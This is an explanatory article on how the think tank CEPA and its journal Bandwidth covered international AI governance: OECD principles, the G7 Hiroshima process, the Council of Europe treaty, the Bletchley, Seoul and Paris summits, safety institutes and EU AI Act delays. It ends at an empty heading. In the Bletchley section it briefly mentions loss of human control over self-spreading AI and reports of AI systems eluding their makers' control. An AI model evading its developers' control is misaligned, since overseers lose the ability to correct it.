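# The Center for European Policy Analysis on international AI summits and global AI governance forums

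## CEPA, Bandwidth and the forums they write about

The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) is a think tank in Washington that works on relations between Europe and the United States. Its fellows and outside contributors have followed governments' attempts to agree on common rules for artificial intelligence. Some of these attempts produced standing written frameworks, such as the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies. Others are summits, where leaders and company heads meet for a day or two and issue a declaration. Meanwhile, many governments shifted their attention from limiting AI's risks to promoting its development and use, and CEPA's writers have debated whether that shift was wise.

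### The think tank and its journal

CEPA describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan. It has its headquarters in Washington and hubs in London and Brussels. Its stated mission is to ensure "a strong and democratic transatlantic alliance for future generations". It advises officials and helps businesses on both sides of the Atlantic to "navigate changing strategic landscapes". Its president, Alina Polyakova, marked the organisation's twentieth year in 2025. In *CEPA at 20 and the Ideas That Shaped 2025*, she promised wider networks "across the political spectrum" and "actionable policy solutions" in 2026.

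CEPA has a technology policy programme, with the motto "Ensuring a Democratic Digital Domain", alongside its work on defence and democratic resilience. All of this work starts from the transatlantic alliance. An AI forum can therefore matter to a CEPA writer because it draws Washington and the European capitals together or pushes them apart, a concern that has little to do with AI.

Bandwidth is the programme's online journal, which CEPA dedicates to "advancing transatlantic cooperation on tech policy". It published thirteen articles in September 2026. Much of the journal is about AI, but it also covers semiconductors, child safety online, Chinese biotechnology and, in CEPA's January 2026 series, whether American platforms should pay European telecoms operators for carrying their traffic. The articles are commentary, and many have their conclusion in the headline, such as "Network Fees: A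 Misguided Idea" and "AI: Let's Not Pause Progress".

Bandwidth publishes articles on the same terms as its sister journal on foreign policy, Europe's Edge, where CEPA attributes all opinions to "the author alone" and adds that they may not represent the views of CEPA or the author's employer. CEPA also says it keeps "a strict intellectual independence policy" across its projects and publications.

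The disclaimer matters to anyone who wants to cite "CEPA's view" of an AI summit. In December 2025, a Bandwidth article warned that American and European entrepreneurs were taking a risk by relying on Chinese open-source AI models. In August 2026, another argued that American bans on such models would backfire. The two opinions are compatible, but readers who took either article as CEPA's position would get a different idea of what CEPA wants depending on which one they read. It is safer to name the author and to credit CEPA only with what it publishes in its own name.

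CEPA thanks "individuals, corporations, foundations, and governments" on its supporters page. The firmest evidence of funding from a technology company comes from Google, whose 2025 list of the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from its US government affairs and public policy team includes CEPA. *Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA)*, a profile by the publisher-rating website Media Bias/Fact Check, also names Amazon Web Services and the arms makers Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems as donors, though this is a second-hand account.

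Foundations also fund CEPA. Grantable's *Center for European Policy Analysis*, a compilation of US tax filings, lists $9.4 million in foundation and similar grants between 2020 and 2024, more than half of it from the Hirsch Family Foundation. In June 2026 the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for European Policy Analysis* (2026) recorded a three-year grant for a coalition against disinformation and illicit finance in Europe, which is separate from the AI work. Google's payments are relevant to readers because the company is subject to some of the rules that Bandwidth articles discuss. The records do not show that any donor shaped an article.

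### Hard law and voluntary commitments

Much of the argument in Bandwidth over AI forums depends on the distinction between hard law, which is binding and enforceable, and voluntary commitments, which governments or companies can break without legal penalty. A voluntary text can still have effects, because legislators copy its wording and a company may not want to be caught breaking a public promise, but those effects depend on somebody choosing to act.

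The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is the oldest of the frameworks in question and the clearest case of a voluntary text that others have copied. More than 50 experts from governments, business, trade unions, universities and civil society prepared the ground in four meetings, and ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five principles for what the OECD calls "trustworthy AI", a label that the EU and the US have also used, each with its own list of criteria:

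1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities.
2. Human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy counted among them. Those who build or run AI should keep human oversight in place.
3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom it harms should get enough information to challenge its output.
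4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly throughout their life, including under foreseeable misuse.
5. Accountability, under which the OECD now also places the tracing of decisions and the management of risk.

The principles come with five recommendations to governments, on investment in research, an environment in which AI can develop, workable regulation, skills and the labour market, and international co-operation.

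All 36 countries that were OECD members in 2019 adopted its AI principles that year. AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that six non-members also adopted them: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the OECD, which now counts 47 adherents to the principles. In June 2019, the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

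The OECD made two revisions in response to generative AI. In November 2023 its Council rewrote the definition of an AI system so that it clearly covered generative models. On 3 May 2024 ministers made broader changes. They added language on disinformation and on deliberate or accidental misuse, called for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability.

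None of this is legally binding. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation, describes an OECD recommendation as a political commitment that adherents are expected to try to carry out. Monitoring is light too. An OECD committee reports to the organisation's Council on the Recommendation's progress, first after five years and then regularly, and an online observatory collects the policies that countries choose to share. The first report, in 2024, found the Recommendation to be a "significant and useful international reference". The OECD was assessing its own work, but outside evidence supports the finding. For example, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI defines an AI system in almost exactly the OECD's words.

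### The Hiroshima AI Process

The OECD's principles address everyone involved with AI, while the Group of Seven (G7) focused on developers of advanced systems. These are roughly what others call frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. Japan held the presidency in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit that May, six months after the release of ChatGPT, the leaders told their ministers to start work on generative AI.

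On 30 October 2023 the leaders issued eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Teramura and Iida (2025), two Japanese officials closely involved in the process, explain in *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* that the code gives specific actions for each principle. Developers should look for risks and reduce them before and after release, and address weaknesses and patterns of misuse after deployment. They should publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, disclose their risk management policies, and guard against cyberattacks and insider threats. Where technically feasible, they should mark AI-generated content so that users can recognise it. The remaining points concern safety research, uses of AI for problems such as climate change, technical standards, and the protection of personal data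 and intellectual property. In December 2023 ministers extended the principles to all AI actors, as appropriate, and added a twelfth on digital literacy and responsible use.

Countries outside the G7 can join a Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024. The group had 66 countries and regions by March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a running record by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington advocacy group. Members need only support the spirit of the principles and the code, so the group's size is weak evidence of how many developers follow them.

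The reporting framework gives better evidence. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to develop a way to monitor the code. After a pilot with 20 organisations in ten countries, the OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025. Developers that want to take part fill in a seven-part questionnaire, which mixes yes-or-no questions with ones that need a written answer and covers topics from how they identify risks to how they label AI-made content. The OECD then lists each organisation on its website and publishes all its answers. Publication lets outsiders compare the answers and complain about them, but Teramura and Iida describe no audit of whether the answers are true.

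Participation has been modest. By July 2025 twenty organisations had filed reports, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, seven Japanese companies and a preparatory school in South Korea. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer had filed one. Amazon had joined the Partners' Community, a group of organisations that support the process, but was not listed among those that had reported. By 4 May 2026 the total had reached 25. In December 2025 G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand. In March 2026 the OECD was testing a streamlined version, and the Friends Group adopted an action plan for the year at a meeting in Tokyo.

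CAIDP belongs to the Partners' Community but has also criticized it. In June 2025 it welcomed the company reports but told the G7 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It wanted enforceable law and urged the G7 governments to ratify the Council of Europe's convention.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its AI convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and states outside Europe may join. The treaty places its duties on governments (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where an AI system violates human rights, the people affected must be able to complain to an authority and have enough information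 to contest the decision. Each party must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "seek to ensure" soften many of these duties and leave governments considerable discretion.

The convention's rules are looser for private companies than for public bodies. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the treaty's purpose, and it must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's main chapters or by taking "other appropriate measures". The declarations recorded in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, already differ. Norway will apply the chapters to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen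 other measures. The EU will apply the chapters through its AI Act, a binding law that it passed in 2024, so the convention may add little to what EU law already requires of companies there.

Legal commentators have objected to this arrangement. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, finds the scope unclear and considers that a serious defect because private companies develop and deploy so much AI. The declarations partly address the objection by putting each government's choice on record, but they don't make those choices uniform, so a company could face different duties in Oslo and Kyiv.

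Opinio Juris also criticises what it calls a "blanket exemption" for national security. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. That condition makes "blanket" a little strong, but in practice a complainant would have to rely on other law, because the convention's own safeguards need not apply. The treaty excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

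Each party must set up or designate an independent body to oversee compliance at home. Parties must also report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably, but it cannot fine anyone, and the treaty creates no court. Enforcement would fall to national authorities and judges.

The treaty's duties cannot yet be enforced. By late October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. Signing shows that a government intends to join but does not yet bind it to the treaty's duties. The Council of Europe says the signatories include all G7 members, but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU's signature. The only signatories outside Europe and the G7 are Israel and Uruguay.

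The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, and a further three-month wait, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. If four more parties ratify in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027 at the earliest.

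| | OECD principles | Hiroshima AI Process | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | 47 adherents | The G7, plus a Friends Group of 66 countries and regions that includes them | 21 signatories, of which one (the EU) has ratified |
| Whom it addresses | Governments and all who build or run AI | Chiefly developers of advanced AI | Governments |
| Legal force | Political commitment only | Voluntary | Binding on parties once in force; not in force in October 2026 |
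| Check on compliance | Periodic report to the OECD Council | Developers' published answers to a questionnaire | National oversight bodies and reports to a Conference of the Parties |

The AI summits are a separate series with no founding treaty. They began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The next summit is in Geneva in 2027.

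## From common principles to safety institutes, 2023 and 2024

Eduardo Castellet Nogués, a programme assistant at CEPA, and Marielle Devos, a summer intern, surveyed governments' responses to ChatGPT in *To Align or Not to Align*, an essay CEPA published in Bandwidth in 2023. They thought democracies were close to agreeing that AI must be "trustworthy" but disagreed on how to achieve this. Europe was pushing ahead with hard law, while the United States preferred voluntary commitments.

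### Shared words, different methods

The EU defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The American definition lists systems that are valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair. Castellet Nogués and Devos separate aim from method, but the definitions already partly reflect the methods. The EU begins with compliance with the law, whereas the American list consists mostly of qualities that a tester could look for in a product.

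Officials had tried to narrow the gap through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for the two sides' economic policymakers. They agreed on a glossary of 65 terms, including "AI bias", "discrimination" and "safety". Castellet Nogués and Devos observed that no concrete commitments had followed, which they blamed on the disagreement over method. A common glossary is still useful because it lets a regulator in Brussels and an engineer in California mean the same thing by "bias", but it doesn't settle who has to test for it or what happens to a company whose product fails.

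The two authors saw the OECD's principles as an attempt to fill this gap. They pointed out that its earlier work had helped set global standards, citing its rules on government access to personal data, which helped negotiators reach the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, an arrangement for sending data across the Atlantic. Those rules are a good example of a voluntary text that contributed to an agreement, but Washington and Brussels both wanted that particular deal, and they had no such deal in view on AI.

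Castellet Nogués and Devos read the G7's Hiroshima summit in a similar way. The leaders had agreed to align their standards and take a risk-based approach, while acknowledging that their visions differed. The essay compares two different risk-based approaches, either of which a government could adopt and still meet its G7 commitment. The EU's AI Act, then under negotiation, sorted systems into four levels of risk and attached duties to each level. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, had published a voluntary framework under which a company assesses how likely a harm is in its own situation.

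The essay also reported that small companies feared the cost of complying with the European method, and that other critics thought its fixed categories would poorly suit models that can do many different tasks. Enforcement was also unsettled. The European Parliament wanted one supervisory agency in each country under an EU office, while the member states and the Commission wanted to let each country have as many authorities as it liked, without EU coordination.

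President Biden complicated the contrast in October 2023 with an executive order on AI. *Global AI Governance*, a German Marshall Fund paper (Tréhu and Jorge Ricart, 2024), presents the order alongside the AI Act as the American form of regulation. But presidents can revoke executive orders, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025, so the simpler contrast of 2023 has held up better.

### Bletchley and Seoul

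On the eve of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, CEPA published a Bandwidth article by Clara Riedl-Riedenstein, an intern, and Bill Echikson, the journal's editor. They described Prime Minister Rishi Sunak as an entrepreneur who had found "a gap in the market". The G7, the OECD, the EU and the US were already working on most AI risks, but had largely avoided talk of existential threats. Sunak therefore built his summit around the misuse of AI, for instance in hacking or biological warfare, and the loss of human control over AI that can spread by itself.

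Riedl-Riedenstein and Echikson were not sure that the gap needed filling, or that Britain was the country to fill it. They reported the objections of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who considered doomsday scenarios "premature" and AI still dumber than cats. LeCun also suspected a commercial motive, since fear of AI gives large companies a reason to keep their code and data closed, which makes it hard for competitors to enter the market. He may be right about the motive, but that doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Loss of control has since become a practical concern. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) mentions "alarming reports" of AI systems eluding their makers' control.

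Riedl-Riedenstein and Echikson foresaw, at best, a joint statement by world leaders with a roadmap for coordination and, at worst, Britain failing to become a key player in AI regulation. The result was closer to the best case, as the EU and 28 countries, including the US, China and India, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls it "a landmark agreement". ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* quotes the declaration's warning that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and lists cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as the main areas of risk.

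The signatories promised to support research on AI safety but accepted no binding duties. Quartz noted that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals. Sunak also announced that AI companies would give governments early access to their systems. *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) found that this promise had few details, and TIME's headline on the article called the summit's progress "limited, but meaningful".

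The institutions that came out of Bletchley lasted longer than the wording agreed there. Sunak had just announced a British AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and develops ways to measure their risks. Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American one during the summit. The meetings also became a series, which Meyer (2023), in Fortune, thought crucial.

Ten governments and the EU signed a second declaration in Seoul in May 2024, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported. It put less emphasis on safety than the first. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the signatories called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and wanted countries' AI rules to be interoperable. A wider group of 27 countries and the EU supported a ministerial statement, according to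 the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Sixteen AI companies also pledged to develop the technology safely.

Seoul's most practical result was a plan to connect the new institutes. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced an International Network of AI Safety Institutes and a first meeting in San Francisco that November, while South Korea promised to set up its own institute. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* (2024) noted the absence of China, which had attended Bletchley. The leaders' summits already showed signs of moving on to other subjects. French officials had told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris, and Allen, in *The AI Seoul Summit*, expected investment and infrastructure to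 be more prominent.

### The November 2024 briefing

CEPA held a press briefing the week before the San Francisco meeting, shortly after Trump won the presidential election. Ronan Murphy of CEPA's Digital Innovation Initiative questioned two of its senior fellows, Heather West in Washington and Echikson in Brussels, and several reporters also asked questions. CEPA published the transcript.

West was enthusiastic, mainly because the participants would be technical experts. She hoped they would leave with a work plan and make progress on the "measurement and science based rules of the road" that governments had outlined in Seoul. She also defended the short guest list, arguing that because countries have very different ideas of what AI safety and security mean, a few aligned governments should agree first and then bring in others. When Murphy asked whether China's limited role would undermine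 the process, she called the smaller list "a pretty productive strategy".

West suggested cybersecurity for the network's early work. Most of the member countries already agreed on how to secure ordinary software, so the institutes could work out which of those practices apply to AI and where there are gaps. She thought this could bring "really immediate progress over the next six months". CEPA had already discussed the subject in May 2024, when Murphy moderated its panel on "Injecting Security into the EU AI Act". The Internet Governance Project's *The New Cyber Diplomacy* (2024) lists the speakers as a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, a US State Department official and a trade policy head from Google.

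Ruth Reader, a health and technology reporter, asked how anyone would measure safety. West replied that "metrics are hard" and suggested starting with what is easy to measure, such as accuracy in a task that demands it. She expected measures of robustness and resilience (roughly, how well a system holds up under difficult conditions) to improve, but doubted that there would ever be a simple formula for them. She said testers could give a model initial scores but would then have to assess it again where people use it, because a hospital needs far more precision than somebody playing with a chatbot.

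Murphy also asked whether countries could have both safety and sovereignty, by which Europeans mean technological self-reliance. "Absolutely", West said. She guessed that about 95% of what countries wanted from AI safety would turn out to be the same, and thought their rules needed to be compatible but not identical. Even that much agreement can leave the hardest issues unresolved. The EU and the US, for example, had agreed on 65 terms but still disagreed about whether to legislate.

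Echikson reported that few people in Brussels were talking about San Francisco. He said Europeans had long seen themselves as the leaders in regulating AI but were now having second thoughts because they feared they had missed the AI revolution. In his account, the AI Act began as a benign technical proposal with a narrow list of high-risk uses. Politicians lengthened the list when ChatGPT frightened them, and were trying to narrow it again as the fear receded. He concluded from the new European commissioners' recent hearings that Brussels would lighten some restrictions, particularly for startups, and talk less about safety and more about innovation. He expected officials to "weaken or dilute the law enough so that it allows innovation".

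Another reason Echikson expected this was that American companies were holding back AI products from Europe or launching them late, citing regulatory uncertainty. He had concluded that a combination of the AI Act, privacy law and antitrust law was responsible. He also suspected that the companies were exaggerating the risks to score political points, and he thought they would eventually release the products in Europe because the market was too big to ignore.

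Reporters pressed West on whether the American institute would survive under Trump, who had promised to repeal Biden's executive order. She said that technical work changes little from one administration to the next, and that Trump's own 2019 executive order on AI had covered similar themes. Biden's order did not mention the institute, she added, so repealing the order would not abolish the institute. It also had industry support, with several hundred members in its consortium. West saw "no reason to believe that we'll be doing the 180" on the institute's work, but said the emphasis would probably change and that nobody knew exactly what was coming.

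### The institutes under a new administration

The San Francisco meeting gave West some of what she wanted. The institutes launched their network on 21 November 2024 and described themselves as technical organisations in its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They had already jointly tested a model in several languages, and delegates pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against deepfakes and fraud, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). But they did not start with cybersecurity. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists their priorities as the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products run on) and risk assessment for advanced systems.

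West argued for starting small and growing later, but the network has not grown, and China remains outside it. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) identified Germany and Italy as potential members at the time of the Seoul launch, yet the 2026 list had the same ten members as in 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

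In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) noted the omission in its headline. The UK government said the "re-focus" reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator; the US had been its first chair. The new name still fairly described what West had hoped the institutes would do.

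In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which is for independent evaluators. It explains how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, keep results comparable by attending to model settings and scoring methods, and draw out a model's best performance. This is compatibility in West's sense, because two institutes with different national rules can compare their findings if they test in similar ways. The Singaporean institute also published advice on testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions, which was close to her point about hospitals and chatbots. The work took far longer than six months, but the Americans stayed in the network, and the guidance builds on a NIST document.

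The institute in Washington survived, as West expected, but the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The latest name follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

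The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. According to ABC News, the centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with its findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House had not released its own voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which it had finalised in August.

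West was right that the institute would outlive Biden's order and that its emphasis would change. She was also right about industry, since OpenAI asked policymakers in 2026 to give the centre more money and support. She was wrong to think that technical work would be safe because it was technical. The administration could weaken the institute without reversing its mission. A testing body that has no permanent head and does not publish its results is of limited use to the public, however good its methods are.

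Britain's position is also relevant to the doubts that Riedl-Riedenstein and Echikson raised in 2023. Three years later, Britain coordinates the international network and pays for a much larger institute than the American one, though it gained that position through testing, not regulation.

### Brussels delays its own rules

Echikson's main forecast came true almost exactly a year later. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported that the Commission wanted to give more time to companies that use "high-risk" AI to analyse CVs, evaluate exams or assess loan applications. Their main duties would begin in December 2027 instead of August 2026. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, an advocacy group, called this "deregulate to accelerate"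 and warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge.

EU governments gave final approval to the changes to the AI Act on 29 June 2026, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026), and the changes took effect in late July. The December 2027 date applies to stand-alone high-risk systems. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). Legislators also exempted machinery from direct application of the Act, although the Commission may add AI requirements through the separate machinery law. The Commission must now publish guidance to help some companies comply with the least possible burden.

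The motives were those Echikson had heard in Brussels. A briefing by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) traces the drive for simplification through successive Council presidencies. In June 2025, Poland's presidency wanted to "support innovation and reduce burdens on businesses", especially smaller ones.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) denies that the regulation suspends the AI Act or amounts to "wholesale deregulation", since the prohibitions, risk categories and sanctions all remain. CCIA Europe (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, complained of "minimal improvements" and of a gap between politicians' talk of simplification and the outcome. The group has a reason to ask for more, but its disappointment still suggests that Brussels did not give up on regulation. Legislators also tightened the Act in places. They banned certain AI-generated sexual deepfakes and,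 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, which moved the law closer to the central oversight that Parliament had wanted in 2023.

Echikson was right about the direction and the reasons, but companies got extra time more than lighter duties. The division that Castellet Nogués and Devos described in 2023 remains. The high-risk rules are still law, and companies will have to comply unless legislators postpone them again. In the United States, Trump asked AI companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them.

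Echikson also told the reporters at the briefing that Europeans were worried about tariffs, especially on German cars, and predicted that AI regulation would not be the focus of any transatlantic quarrel under Trump. That prediction failed about three months later, when Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's rules at the Paris summit.

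## The Paris summit and the turn to innovation, 2025

Vance was speaking at the AI Action Summit, which France hosted with India in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The organisers had dropped "safety" from the title. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli of CSIS read the new name as a move from managing AI's risks to promoting its adoption. *The Paris Summit*, a commentary by Torchio and Tasin (2025) for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, lists the programme's five themes as AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. The larger attendance helped France, which was looking for investors, but made agreement harder.

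### The declaration and the two refusals

The declaration is short and broad. Its priorities, in the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, include wider access to AI, safe and trustworthy systems, competitive markets, good effects on jobs, and environmental sustainability. A group of founding members launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, and the signatories backed observatories to study AI's effects on work and energy use. The text acknowledges the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima AI Process without giving any of them a new task. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there. The declaration adds no safety commitment of its own, though Caroli went a little too far in writing that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

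Canada's list of signatories has 58 countries, including China and India, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. About twice as many signed in Paris as at Bletchley, but the United States and Britain, which had signed at Bletchley and founded the first AI safety institutes, did not.

Explaining Britain's position, a spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security, according to *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). He denied that Britain was following the Americans. In *Expert Comment*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green suspected that alignment with Washington was part of the reason. Days later, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, which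 is consistent with the government's stated concern about national security.

Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason. Caroli reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Torchio and Tasin added that the delegation objected to a role for the United Nations and to mentions of existential risk. The published declaration doesn't mention existential risk, so if their report is right, that objection must have concerned an earlier draft.

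### Vance's speech and the investment pledges

Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. According to Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), he said that American AI would remain the world's standard and that the United States would be other countries' partner of choice. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and should make workers more productive without replacing them.

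Vance criticised the EU's Digital Services Act for making companies police content and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for its cost to small firms. Like LeCun before Bletchley, he suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to protect their own position. But he also said that America wanted to "partner with all of you", provided that international rules encouraged the development of AI.

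European leaders also came to talk about growth. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI infrastructure. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, presented InvestAI, a €200 billion initiative. Caroli explains that European companies and investors pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission added €50 billion. DW noticed that von der Leyen used the words "rules" and "regulations" only once. She said that AI "has to be safe" but also promised to cut red tape, in keeping with the change of mood that Echikson had reported from Brussels three months earlier.

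### Chavez on sovereignty and the third way

Pablo Chavez, writing for CEPA's Bandwidth, saw the summit mainly as a contest over AI sovereignty. Chavez had held policy posts at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, and was an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. CNAS posted the opening of his article on its site as *France Pursues an AI "Third Way"* (2025).

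Chavez defines AI sovereignty as a national policy of keeping AI models, infrastructure and data in the hands of domestic actors. France had already begun a push for "cloud sovereignty" in 2021, which led to strict security and ownership rules for certain foreign-owned data centres in the country. The EU had also just announced support for OpenEuroLLM, a project to train open-source European models mainly on European-owned supercomputers.

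Chavez saw two changes in Macron's position in February 2025. Macron's language was sharper, and he now named the United States and China as Europe's main competitors, though he left more room for working with the Americans. He had also stopped presenting sovereignty as something France or Europe would achieve alone. His "third way" was an alliance of European and non-European countries, with India as a leading member, that would rely on one another to reduce their dependence on Washington and Beijing. The Bertelsmann Foundation quotes Macron as saying of France and India that "we don't want to depend on anyone". Chavez was unsure how far Prime Minister Narendra Modi would go along, and expected Modi's upcoming meeting with Trump to affect this.

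The distinction changes how one judges foreign investment. Chavez's example of the third way is the €109 billion plan, which he calls France's answer to Stargate, a $500 billion American AI infrastructure project. Its backers include the United Arab Emirates, Canadian investors and French companies such as Orange and Thales. The European Conservative's *Macron Touts Major Investments at Paris AI Summit* argues that such largely foreign investment disregards French sovereignty. That objection is fair under the ordinary definition of sovereignty, but it misses the point under Macron's, because an alliance needs partners who invest.

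But American investors are also part of the plan, so Chavez infers that the third pole will be closer to the United States than to China. The plan probably depends on the United States for more than money. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the design of the chips used to train large models, so a data centre built near Paris with Emirati money may still need American hardware.

Chavez attributes Macron's focus on sovereignty largely to recent American policy. Biden's "AI diffusion rule" would have limited exports of advanced chips to most countries, and Trump had not revoked it at the time. Both administrations wanted AI development to happen in the United States. Chavez also cites DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release suggested that a laboratory with fewer resources could compete. That was encouraging for Mistral, France's leading AI developer, but it also meant Europe might fall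 behind China as well as the United States.

These causes explain the urgency of the turn to innovation better than the idea behind it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already described Macron as repeatedly advocating a European third way, and traced his promotion of openness in AI to at least 2018. Well before Trump's election or R1's release, French officials had also planned to make safety one of the summit's five topics.

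Chavez wanted Washington to compete with the third way by offering partners something better. The United States would be a principal member of the arrangement, invest in joint projects, and share technology in a way that respected each partner's self-determination. The partners would also work together on security risks such as those R1 might pose. He thought Washington could build on Vance's speech. Without such an offer, he warned, America First could become "America Alone" and damage the leadership Trump wanted.

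Vance invited other countries to follow the American model if it made sense for them, but he also said that America "cannot and will not accept" tighter rules on its technology companies. A partner exercising "self-determination" might well want such rules, and Chavez does not say who should then give way. Washington did make offers to partner countries in New Delhi a year later.

His warning also assumes that partners have an alternative. Later writing for CEPA casts doubt on whether Europe could manage alone. ITIF's *Pursuing Digital Sovereignty Could Cost Europe Estimated Trillions Over 10 Years* (2026) draws on an October 2025 CEPA paper by Nicklas Lundblad and concludes that complete technological independence would be prohibitively expensive, if Europe could achieve it at all. Echikson wrote for CEPA that Europe "can achieve interdependence, not independence". Both arguments are stronger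 against ordinary sovereignty than against the third way, which would spread the cost among its members.

European leaders still pursued digital sovereignty. France and Germany held a summit on it in Berlin on 18 November 2025, where Chancellor Friedrich Merz called for "radical simplification" of European regulation, according to Science Business' *France leads push for widespread adoption of European AI*. The Commission proposed its delay to the AI Act the next day.

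### Security, guardrails and simpler rules

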